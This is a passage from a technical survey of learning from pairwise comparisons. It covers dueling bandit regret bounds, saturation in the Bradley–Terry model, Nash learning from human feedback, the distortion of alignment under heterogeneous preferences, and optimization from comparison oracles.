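1. It finds the utility function under which the overseer's past choices are most likely. A function that gave a losing report a lead of 2 explains that choice badly, because it put the chance of such a loss at only 12%.
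2. It keeps every utility function that explains the past choices almost as well. If the margin is wide enough, the true function is very probably among them.
3. It picks the option with the highest utility according to the best fit. Call this option A.
4. It picks a rival B. Each candidate's score is its utility according to the best fit, plus twice the most by which any function still in the set raises the candidate relative to A.
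5. It shows A and B and records the overseer's choice.

Suppose the best fit values three reports at 1, 0.8 and 0.3. The director has often compared the first two, and no function in the set raises the second relative to the first by more than 0.05. The third report has an unusual format, and one function raises it by 0.8, which would make it the best of the three. As a rival to the first report, the second scores 0.8 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, the third scores 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.9, and the first itself scores 1. The learner therefore shows the director the first and third reports. If the director keeps rejecting the third, the functions that favour it drop out of the set and its score falls. Once no rival scores above 1, the learner shows the first report against itself.

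The scoring rule looks arbitrary, but it makes the proof work. If the true utility function is in the set, the combined shortfall of the two options is at most

(error of the best fit) + 2 × (error of the function that favoured B)

where both errors concern the difference in utility between A and B. The learner could have picked the truly best option as the rival, together with the true utility function. It picked B because B's score was at least as high, and this limits how much better the best option can be. The best option then drops out of the calculation, because the best fit can't value it above A.

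A round can therefore have high regret only if the learner is badly wrong about the comparison it requested. The overseer's choices then help correct the error, as long as they are informative enough.

### Saturation

Some choices carry very little information. The table shows an option's chance of being chosen under the Bradley–Terry model, given its lead in utility over the other option. The slope is the rate at which that chance rises as the lead grows.

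| Lead in utility | Chance of winning | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

A few dozen comparisons are usually enough to tell a lead of 0 from a lead of 2. To tell a lead of 8 from a lead of 10, the learner has to distinguish one loss in about 3,000 comparisons from one in about 22,000, a problem called saturation. If the director compares a decent report with gibberish a hundred times, the decent report wins every time, and the learner can't estimate how good it is.

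The constant κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope for any pair of options. If utilities range from −S to S, the lead can reach 2S, and κ is roughly e^(2S). Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that even S = 5 makes κ more than 22,000. κ multiplies the regret because the proofs first bound the learner's error about chances of winning, then divide by the slope to get its error about utility. The older proofs used the smallest slope for every pair.

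Such a bound can be useless in practice. With S = 5 and ten features, pair regret can't exceed 10 per round, but the bound κd√T, ignoring constant factors, doesn't limit average regret to less than 10 until round 485 million.

### Removing κ from the leading term

The smallest slope applies only to pairs that are far apart. When both options are close to the best, they are also close to each other, and the slope is near 0.25. A learner that has nearly converged mostly shows such pairs, so κ should matter only early on. Two papers from September 2026 made this argument rigorous for general classes of utility functions.

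Zhang and colleagues divide the rounds into two groups. In the first group, both errors in the bound above are below some threshold, so the two options must be nearly as good as the best one. The slope is then well above its minimum, and regret grows like √T without a factor of κ. In the other rounds, at least one error exceeds the threshold. These rounds can add a lot of regret, but their number grows only logarithmically with T, because a function that is badly wrong soon stops fitting the data. The learner doesn't need to determine which group a round belongs to.

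Learning from noisy comparisons requires both options to be good. If A is excellent and B is poor, A wins almost every time, so the learner finds out little about A. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a developer who cares only about the first option should control the regret of both.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, picks the two options together. It looks for the pair with the largest value of

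(estimated utility of A) + (estimated utility of B) + (disagreement about the gap)

where the disagreement is the largest difference between two plausible functions' estimates of A's lead over B. The disagreement is zero if A and B are the same option, so the rule discourages comparing an option with itself while much is still uncertain. The pair regret in each round is at most the disagreement. Low regret also means that the two options are close together, where choices are informative, and the proof uses this to confine κ to a term that hardly grows with T.

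Both papers give explicit bounds for linear utilities. The table shows how many rounds it takes under each bound to bring average regret down to a given level when S = 5 and d = 10. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so the comparison is only rough.

| Bound | Regret | Rounds to reach 0.1 | Rounds to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier algorithms | κd√T | 5 trillion | 500 trillion |
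| SI-CDB | d√(ST) + κ²d²S² | 12 trillion | 120 trillion |
| GINOP | d√T + κd³ | 220 million | 2 billion |
| Without any κ | d√T | 10,000 | 1 million |

Removing κ from the leading term doesn't make the guarantee practical. In this example, the lower-order term of GINOP's bound is larger than the leading term until about round 5 trillion. SI-CDB's bound is tighter than the earlier ones only if the target is strict. A person making one choice a minute during working hours would need about 1,800 years to make 220 million choices.

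These are upper bounds, so the algorithms may do much better. In simulations with 30 options, ten features and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than the earlier algorithms for linear utilities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues explain that the earlier algorithms use κ to decide how much to explore, so a large κ harms their performance as well as their guarantees.

For other kinds of utility function, measures of complexity replace d. One is a version of the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, at each step, some function that fits all the earlier comparisons is still badly wrong about the next. For linear utilities this length is about d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also calculate it for kernel methods, which can represent many smooth functions. Neither paper calculates it for a large neural network, so the theorems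 don't yet give a number for a language model.

The two papers use different versions of this measure. Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticize the version that SI-CDB builds on because its original form doesn't limit the regret incurred before the errors become small, which can grow in proportion to T. SI-CDB avoids this by limiting the number of rounds before that point, but this introduces the κ² in its bound.

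Both algorithms also have to search through all plausible utility functions in every round. The guarantee for SI-CDB assumes this search is exact, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient method for general classes to future work. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, had already found an efficient algorithm for a related problem. It models the chance that one option beats another instead of modeling utilities, and runs in polynomial time if a good regression method is available.

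### Are choices as good as scores?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct observations of utility, which is true of the leading term of the regret. For linear utilities, GINOP has regret of order d√T, as does a learner that receives a noisy score for each option. The orders match because a dueling learner ends up comparing the best option with itself, where the slope is 0.25 however wide the range of utilities is.

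In at least one case, learners can't do much better with comparisons than with scores. Suppose each option passes a test with probability equal to its utility. A learner can then simulate a comparison by testing both options. If only one passes, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. Option A beats option B with probability (1 + U(A) − U(B))/2, so the link function is linear. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses a reduction of this kind to show that any dueling algorithm for the linear link yields an algorithm for direct scores with twice the regret. A known limit on how well learners can do with scores therefore also applies to comparisons, up to a factor of two.

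These theorems assume that direct scores are correct on average, but people's scores often aren't. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, note that raters use numerical scales differently, and that choosing between two options is easier for people and more consistent. If the director marks every report more harshly on Mondays, this distorts the scores but not the choices between two reports read on the same Monday. Choices can therefore be better than scores in practice, for a reason the theorems leave out.

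However, choices depend only on differences in utility, so a learner can use them to find the best available report but not to determine whether it is good enough to base a loan on.

This makes it harder to explore safely. Standard algorithms sometimes show people two poor options because the comparison is informative. Deb and colleagues require that the better option in each pair, totaled over the rounds so far, be nearly as good as what a trusted existing system would have shown. They had to define "good" as the chance of beating the best available option, because the learner can't estimate absolute utility. When the safety margin runs out, their algorithm shows the trusted system's option next to an informative rival. Showing the trusted option twice would be equally safe, but the learner would gain nothing. In simulations, their algorithms always met the safety requirement, while versions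 without this constraint violated it in the early rounds in nearly all settings. The leading term of their bound for linear utilities still contains κ.

### Counting wins instead of utility

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a method for training language models that avoids the exponential factor by changing the definition of regret. They observe that one response often beats another almost every time, for example when a question has a single correct answer. The Bradley–Terry model can describe this only with a wide range of utilities. Earlier guarantees for RLHF with fresh comparisons needed a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the width of this range, R_max = 2S.

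Chen and colleagues measure regret in win rates, as Yue and colleagues had done. Their learner competes against a reference model called the sampler, and its regret is the optimal model's win rate against the sampler minus its own. Errors in estimating win rates therefore enter the regret directly, and the proof doesn't have to divide by a tiny slope.

But a learner with low regret of this kind can still be much worse than the optimal model. Suppose the sampler is so poor that the learner beats it 99% of the time and the optimal model would beat it 99.99% of the time. The difference in win rates is less than 0.01, but if each model's responses never varied in quality, the learner's would be 4.6 points of utility worse than the optimal model's.

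The algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the sampler in stages. The learner trains until its win rate is close to the optimal model's, then becomes the sampler for the next stage. While the sampler is poor, each stage raises its utility by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the sampler is good enough that a shortfall in win rate converts to a shortfall in utility by a factor of 20R_max instead of an exponential factor.

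The final guarantee is that the trained model's utility is within ε of the optimal model's after on the order of d × R_max⁷/ε² comparisons. Unlike a regret bound, it does not cover the quality of outputs during training. The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models.

The seventh power of R_max is still large. At R_max = 10 it is 10 million, compared with about 485 million for κ², the corresponding exponential factor in the older linear bounds. Below an R_max of about 7, κ² is smaller.

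Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model as the overseer. After three rounds of training, its win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO, so the practical gain was small.

Another of their experiments shows the effect of saturation more clearly. They trained one model on comparisons between two of its own responses, and another on comparisons between its own response and one from the initial model. After three rounds, both beat the initial model about 90% of the time. But for the model trained on comparisons with the initial model, the rewards of its responses barely changed between rounds two and three. It was already winning most of these comparisons, so it had little left to learn from them.

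### What the guarantees assume about the overseer

The results for hidden utilities assume realizability, meaning that the true utility function is among the candidates. Exploration makes a failure of this assumption harder to notice. When it fails, every function the learner keeps is wrong in some way. These functions may all rank the current report highest, and then the learner stops exploring.

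The learner also has to know the link function. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) ran experiments with three of them in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*. If A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2, A wins 80% of the time under their linear link and 65% under the Bradley–Terry link. The wrong link also distorts predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the linear link implies that A beats C 90% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry link implies 84%. Neither link can represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

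The analyses also assume that errors in different rounds are independent. But the director's errors may all come from a single false belief, such as that long reports are thorough. After a thousand choices, the learner would treat this belief as a thousand independent pieces of evidence and confidently reject the true utility function. The guarantees in this section don't cover such errors, though guarantees for corrupted feedback cover some of them.

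For a learner more capable than its overseer, the most doubtful assumption is that the overseer's choices track true utility over the whole range of options. At saturation, the overseer picks the better option almost every time. Above the overseer's ceiling, two reports may differ greatly in value, but the overseer can't see the difference and picks each about half the time. The learner then estimates that the reports are equally good.

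The fix for saturation makes this problem worse. SI-CDB and GINOP get their better bounds from comparisons between two options that are both close to the best, because these are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model. If the director can't judge the best reports, the learner gains the least from those comparisons.

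## Comparisons that fit no single score

Circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent, can come from one person with limited attention, or from a group whose members are all perfectly consistent. Suppose the 20 members of the bank's credit committee read three loan reports. Eight members rank them A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and seven rank them C, A, B. If the learner asks a random member to choose between two reports, the chances of winning are as follows:

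| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | – | 75% | 40% |
| Report B | 25% | – | 65% |
| Report C | 60% | 35% | – |

No set of utilities fits these choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. "The best report" therefore needs another definition.

### Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners

- A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. None of the three reports does.
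- A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. Each report beats one, so all three tie.
- A Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. A wins with 57.5%, compared with 47.5% for C and 45% for B.
- A von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that no rival beats more than half the time. Here the lottery picks A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%.

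The lottery wins 50% of the time against A (0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.5 × 60%), and also against B and C. C beats A only narrowly, so the lottery must include a large share of C to offset A's heavy wins over B.

Real preferences may have no Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the example of MSLR-WEB10k, a web search dataset. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner because it always exists. Suppose two players each submit a report and a random committee member chooses between them. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some lottery over reports wins at least half the time against anything the opponent submits, and this lottery is the von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only such lottery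 is to submit it every time.

Dudík and colleagues also note that identical copies of an option can change the Copeland and Borda winners. If the committee receives two copies of report C, B beats two reports while the others beat one each, so B becomes the Copeland winner. With three copies, B becomes the Borda winner too. The von Neumann lottery changes only by splitting C's 50% among the copies. This stability is useful for language models, which can write any number of near-copies of the same answer.

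### How fast a learner can find each winner

The table shows how regret grows with the number of rounds T and options K, leaving out constant factors. Each row measures regret against its own kind of winner. The first two rates depend on how clearly the options differ, while the last two hold however small the differences are.

| Winner | Regret | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | log T | Fixed |
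| Copeland | log T | Fixed |
| Borda | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | May change every round |
| von Neumann | √(KT log K) | May change every round |

Dudík and colleagues report that most earlier algorithms achieve the logarithmic rates, and that one of these algorithms works for any fixed preferences. A Copeland winner is still harder to find than a Condorcet winner. The learner can confirm a Condorcet winner from its K − 1 contests with the other options. To confirm a Copeland winner, the learner may also have to settle contests between worse options, to make sure none of them has more wins.

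Estimating an option's Borda score requires showing people poor options, because the score depends on how the option does against every rival. If the two best scores differ by Δ, estimating all K scores accurately enough to find the winner takes about K/Δ² random comparisons, each of which adds substantial regret. Skipping those comparisons adds regret of up to Δ per round, or ΔT over T rounds. The two totals are equal when Δ is about (K/T)^(1/3), and each is then about K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For three options and a million rounds, that is about 14,000, compared with about 1,800 for the von Neumann rate.

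Dudík and colleagues find a von Neumann winner by running two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other. In each round, both copies pick an option, and the copy whose option wins scores 1 while the other scores −1. The algorithm guarantees that each copy's total is at most G below what the best fixed option would have scored against the other copy's picks, whatever those picks are. The two totals sum to zero, so the best fixed option's combined score against the two copies' picks is at most 2G. With K options and T rounds, G is of order √(KT log K).

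The method also works for policies, which choose an option for each request, but it has to store a weight for every policy, which is impossible for a language model. Versions that instead rely on an ordinary classification algorithm have regret of order T^(2/3).

### Preferences that change

The committee might care most about fuel prices in one quarter and about lawsuits in the next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, let preferences change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on the learner's choices. They proved the T^(2/3) rate for Borda scores and showed that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

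They also studied the case in which the options shown affect what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user looks for. This multiplies regret by the cube root of the number of steps in a session, so regret doubles in eight-step sessions.

Low regret is a weaker guarantee when preferences change, because regret compares the learner only with the best fixed policy. If the committee reverses all its preferences halfway through, every report's Borda score averages 50% over the whole run. A learner that showed A throughout would then have no regret, even though the committee came to dislike A.

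### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023 Munos and colleagues applied the two-player game to language models, calling the method Nash learning from human feedback. In place of a reward model that scores one output, it uses a preference model that compares two. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines it, this model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one output to the other. The aim is to find the policy π with the best result against its strongest rival:

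maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This equilibrium is also called the von Neumann winner. If a single utility explains everyone's choices, the best output is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium always produces it.

Developers usually also penalize each player for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. With a penalty of strength λ, the game has exactly one equilibrium. A model can approach it by playing against itself, updating the probability of each output y as follows:

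new π(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηλ) × π_ref(y)^(ηλ) × exp(η × P(y beats π))

where η is the step size. Outputs that do well against the current model become more likely, and the reference model pulls the probabilities back.

Without the penalty, this update can cycle. If the learner starts by showing the committee's three reports equally often, A wins 55% of the time, more than B or C, so A's share rises. But once A is common, C starts to win more often, and later B does. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites proofs that, in such games, the average of all the lotteries played approaches the equilibrium while the latest one moves away from it. For a language model, playing the average would mean storing every past version and picking one at random for each request. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the final model approaches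 the equilibrium.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) achieves this by taking a trial step before each real one. The method measures how each output would do against the trial version of the model, then returns to the original version and uses those results to take the real step. Each real step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium of the penalized game by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.01, a thousand steps make the distance more than 20,000 times smaller. Errors in the estimated win rates leave some distance that further steps don't remove, and a weaker penalty makes it larger.

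The penalty also shifts the equilibrium towards the reference model. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that a related algorithm does not need the penalty. After an initial phase, the final model approaches the original equilibrium at an exponential rate, provided that some equilibrium gives every output a positive probability.

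The committee's lottery meets this condition, but a language model may not, because it can write gibberish that loses to everything, and no equilibrium includes such outputs. The rate is also proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a thousand outputs, that cube is at most one billionth. Both papers' proofs treat the model as a table with a separate entry for each output, so they don't fully cover neural networks.

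### What the equilibrium is worth

In equilibrium, overseers prefer any given rival to the model at most half the time on average. This doesn't establish how good the outputs are. The committee's lottery would be the same if all three reports were worthless. If most members preferred any report that left out the shipping company's fraud to any report that exposed it, the equilibrium model's reports would never mention the fraud.

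The guarantee holds equally well for a learner far more capable than its overseers, because it doesn't depend on the overseers being right. But such a learner can produce more persuasive outputs, which win the overseers' comparisons whether or not they are true.

Even if each person judges correctly what is good for them, the equilibrium can have low average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and some maximum, R_max. They proved that the best possible average utility is at most

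(R_max / 2) × (1 + e^−R_max) / (1 − e^−R_max)

times the equilibrium's. At R_max = 5, this factor is 2.5, so the equilibrium could be worth only 39% of the best policy.

The proof starts from the fact that the equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. The link function is curved, but within this range the probability that A beats B is at most

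1/2 + U(A)/4 − c × U(B)

where c is the lead over 50% that an advantage of R_max gives, divided by R_max. At R_max = 5, c is 0.493/5, or about 0.099. This limit is linear, so it also holds for averages over people and outputs. If the winning probability is at least 1/2, the equilibrium's average utility must be at least 4c times the best policy's, and 4c is 0.39.

Gölz and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a smaller factor than the equilibrium's from one comparison per person. For large R_max, ordinary RLHF's factor is at least twice the equilibrium's. If developers restrict how far the model can move from the reference model, the equilibrium's factor stays the same, but RLHF's can grow exponentially with R_max.

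### Why pooled comparisons hide average utility

Suppose 10% of people prefer report A by 5 points of utility and the other 90% prefer B by 0.22. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a randomly chosen person picks each report half the time, but A's average utility is 0.3 higher. Swapping A and B in this example leaves the choices evenly split but makes B better on average. An algorithm given only the choices can't distinguish the two cases, however many people are surveyed.

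Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved a general version for any continuous link function. If we multiply the utilities of everyone in a population by 1,000, then add indifferent people until the original group makes up one in 1,000, the average utilities stay the same but almost every choice becomes a coin toss. Such choices are consistent with any ranking of the outputs, so no algorithm can reliably do better than guessing with a number of comparisons that depends only on the average utilities.

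RLHF and DPO rank outputs by their Borda scores instead, with rivals drawn from the training data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time and is the Borda winner.

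Borda scores also depend on which outputs developers choose to compare, and more data of the same kind wouldn't remove that dependence. In an analysis of 1,519 Pew survey questions using estimated utilities, changing the mix of competing answers could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

Knowing who made each choice can remove the obstacle. If developers know that the same person made two choices, they can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct DPO. An exact solution is possible if every type of person compares every pair.

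Suppose A's lead over B is 2 for one type, −1 for another and 0.5 for a third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of all three choosing A rather than all three choosing B are e² × e^−1 × e^0.5, or e^1.5. Dividing the log-odds, 1.5, by three gives A's average lead, 0.5. This method uses only unanimous choices, and ten types, all nearly indifferent, would agree on only about one pair in 500.

Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of people, no direct training loss can both find the right policy and use the disagreements between them. Developers can use those disagreements by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results. The average still gives less weight to people who choose erratically, because their erratic choices make their differences in utility look smaller.

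Developers who know something about their users can also give different groups different outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound of Gölz and colleagues to every group at once, even when groups overlap. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite output and the model is free to produce it, the factor for that group approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the factor for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

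### Trade-offs across requests

Comparisons can leave out essential information even with only one overseer. Suppose model A fixes a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B improves the style of two other answers. B wins two comparisons and A wins one, but the overseer might value the medical correction far more than both style improvements.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no algorithm can always pick the overseer's preferred model from such comparisons. Their proof uses two models, each better on one of two requests. One overseer cares more about the first request and another cares more about the second, but both make the same choice on each request. The algorithm receives the same data from either overseer, so it has to pick the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

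The problem disappears if one model can give the best answer to every request. In practice, training often improves some answers at the expense of others. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum found that training raised the loss on 27% of the requests they tracked.

The proof assumes that the overseer never errs. If the overseer erred as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the error rate would show how much better one option is than the other. But people reject an obvious spelling mistake and obviously dangerous medical advice almost equally often, and most datasets contain only one choice per pair.

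As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They proved that enough of these ratings identify the preferred model if the amounts measure utility accurately. They collected ratings for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each rating took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice.

In a test with 401 cases, labelers compared two models that differed on three requests. Training on the ratings favoured the model that the labeler preferred overall in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the ratings favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, and training on choices did so 33% of the time.

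Ratings can tell the learner how much an overseer cares about a difference, but only if the overseer notices it.

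## Finding an optimum by comparing nearby options

An overseer who can only choose between two options can still guide a learner in small steps. The learner changes its output slightly, the overseer picks the better version, and the learner moves towards it. Suppose the bank's AI system has a few numerical settings, such as the length of its reports and the weight they give to fuel prices. The director compares reports written with slightly different settings, and the system moves its settings towards those of the report the director prefers.

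In optimization theory the director is a comparison oracle, a source that receives two points and returns only which has the higher utility, sometimes wrongly. Unlike algorithms such as SI-CDB, the learner doesn't need to model the director's utility function, but the function does need a suitable shape. Most results assume that it is concave, meaning that utility halfway between two settings is at least the average of their utilities. A concave function has no lower peaks where the learner could get stuck, so going uphill always leads towards the best option. The papers usually minimize a convex function, the negative of utility, which is why the field is called dueling convex optimization.

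### How one comparison gives a direction

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, analysed a simple algorithm. Write x for the current settings, a list of d numbers. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It picks a random direction u of length 1.
2. It shows the overseer the options x + δu and x − δu, where δ is small.
3. It moves x a short distance η towards the winner.
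4. If x has left the permitted range, it returns to the nearest permitted point.

With two settings, the options can be drawn as points on a map where utility rises towards the east. The overseer prefers whichever option is further east, which is the north-eastern one if the random direction runs from south-west to north-east, and the south-eastern one if it runs from north-west to south-east. Over many rounds the moves north and south cancel out, while the moves east add up. If the overseer never errs, the average step moves east by 64% of its length. With d settings the share is about 0.8/√d, or 8% for 100 settings, because most random directions are nearly at right angles to the direction in which utility rises.

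The proof tracks the squared distance from x to the best settings. On average, a step changes it by −2ηm + η², where m measures how well the steps point towards the best settings. As long as x is more than ε short of the best utility, m stays above some minimum. If η equals that minimum, the squared distance falls by at least η² per round. With a starting distance of 1 and η = 0.01, it would reach zero within 10,000 rounds, so by then the learner must have visited settings with utility within ε of the best.

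The minimum, and therefore the number of comparisons, depends on how reliable the overseer is when the two options are close.

### Exact choices and a constant error rate

If the overseer always picks the better option, the algorithm needs on the order of d/ε comparisons. The overseer's choices show the direction in which utility increases but not how fast it increases, because doubling every utility would leave every choice unchanged.

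A learner can find the uphill direction more precisely by weighing settings against each other. Suppose the director likes a slightly longer report and slightly more weight on fuel prices. The learner increases one and reduces the other, and the director's choice shows which change matters more. Each further comparison halves the possible range of the ratio between their effects. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) uses a routine of this kind. By its formula, 1,585 comparisons are enough for 100 settings to find a direction of length 1 with an error of at most 0.005.

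In each iteration, their method, published in November, estimates the uphill direction, searches along it for the best point, and then searches a plane that contains the starting point and the new point and runs parallel to the sum of all the directions so far. This sum carries information from earlier iterations. With exact searches, the shortfall after K iterations is at most of order 1/K², so the number of comparisons needed grows as d/√ε, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of d/ε. Over a wide range of targets, no method could do much better even if the overseer reported exact utilities. For very strict targets, another known method needs fewer comparisons, about d².

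These methods are much more practical when software makes the comparisons than when people do. With 100 settings, reducing the largest possible starting shortfall by a factor of 50 takes about 218,000 comparisons for the directions alone. The plane searches also have to detect differences in utility about 10²² times smaller than that shortfall, and Richtárik and Mahran warn that ordinary computer arithmetic may not be precise enough.

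An overseer with a constant error rate is only slightly harder to learn from. If the director picks the better report 60% of the time, however close the two are, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. The majority of 101 answers is wrong about 2% of the time, and the majority of 501 almost never is. Richtárik and Mahran show that their rate still holds with such errors, apart from the extra questions that repetition requires. But repetition doesn't remove errors that come from a false belief, and the best achievable rate with such persistent errors is still unknown.

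Asking the overseer to choose among more options helps less than one might expect. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (Saha, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies an overseer who picks the best of m options in each round. The number of rounds falls only by a factor proportional to log m, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. Going from 2 options to 1,024 therefore makes learning about ten times as fast, but the overseer must read 1,024 reports in each round. Comparing m separate pairs in parallel reduces the number of rounds by a factor of m, up to d, but the overseer still makes about the same number of choices in total.

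### When exact choices reveal less than noisy ones

Whitfill and Slocum found that error-free choices can fail to show which of two models is better overall. In *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) proved a similar result for small steps. When utility is averaged over many requests, error-free choices, however many are collected, may not show even whether to turn a setting up or down.

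The problem goes away if the overseer's reliability declines smoothly as the options become closer, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues show that the learner can estimate the average slope, up to an unknown positive multiple, from such choices without knowing the link function.

### Why a flat link function slows learning

Fading reliability has a cost, however. As the learner approaches the best settings, nearby options become almost equal in utility and the overseer's choices become almost random. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how much this slows learning. They describe the overseer by a minimum chance of choosing correctly, which for small gaps in utility is

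1/2 + μ × gap^p

The exponent p measures how flat the link function is near zero. At p = 0 the error rate is constant. The Bradley–Terry model has p = 1, as does an overseer who estimates each option's value with normally distributed error and picks the higher estimate. A larger p describes an overseer who judges big differences well but hardly notices small ones.

The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the overseer's edge over a coin toss, so it scales roughly as 1/gap^(2p), where the gap is the difference in utility between the two options. The table shows how many comparisons a majority vote needs to identify the better option 95% of the time, if the overseer is right 75% of the time at a gap of 1 (μ = 0.25).

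| Gap in utility | Constant error rate (p = 0) | Fading (p = 1) | Flatter (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 110,000 | 1.1 billion |

With a gap of 0.01, the director picks the better report 50.25% of the time at p = 1 and 50.0025% of the time at p = 2.

The same powers appear in the rates for whole algorithms. Jamieson and colleagues proved that, for strongly concave utilities, which fall away from the peak at least as fast as some parabola, getting within ε of the peak utility takes at least on the order of d/ε^(2p) comparisons when p is above 0. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore multiplies this minimum by 100 at p = 1, by 10,000 at p = 2 and by a million at p = 3. With a constant error rate, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

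Their own algorithm matches the power of ε. It picks one setting at random, searches for its best value by repeatedly narrowing the range, and repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. Two options might be so close that this would take too long, so the algorithm also tries a third, equally spaced point. A strongly concave function can't be flat across all three, so at least one pair differs enough to give an answer.

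Saha, Koren and Mansour extended the results to utilities that are concave but not strongly concave. Their bound is of order 1/ε^(4p), which improves to 1/ε³ for the Bradley–Terry model. Their analysis depends on the shape of the link function only near zero, where the learner makes most of its comparisons.

At p = 1, choices are about as informative as scores with random errors. For strongly concave utilities, the shortfall after T rounds is of order 1/√T with either. When p is above 1, choices are worse than scores. Jamieson and colleagues also note that the shortfall would be of order 1/T if the learner received noisy measurements of the slope. An overseer's correction resembles a slope measurement more than a choice does.

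### How far apart the two options should be

A learner can avoid some near-ties by comparing options that are further apart. Suppose it is adjusting one setting, utility falls by the square of the distance from the best value, and the current value is 0.1 too high. If the learner compares values 0.01 above and below the current one, their utilities differ by 0.004, and a Bradley–Terry overseer picks the better option 50.1% of the time. If it compares values 1 above and below, the utilities differ by 0.4, and the overseer picks the better option 60% of the time.

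This works because the hill in the example is symmetrical. If utility fell twice as steeply below the best value as above it, the wider comparison would still give clearer feedback, but it would favour the higher option and send the learner the wrong way.

Chen and colleagues calculated how far apart the compared options should be when estimating how fast the chance of winning changes with a small move. A wider spacing h increases the systematic error in proportion to h, but reduces the number of comparisons needed to average out the noise, which is proportional to d²/(h²ε²). Keeping the error near ε therefore requires a spacing of about ε and d²/ε⁴ comparisons. If the hill's curvature also changes gradually, the systematic error is only of order h², so the spacing can be about √ε and d²/ε³ comparisons are enough. For ten settings (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, that is a million comparisons in the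 first case and 100,000 in the second, ignoring constants. No estimator can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, however it picks the pairs and even if it knows the link function.

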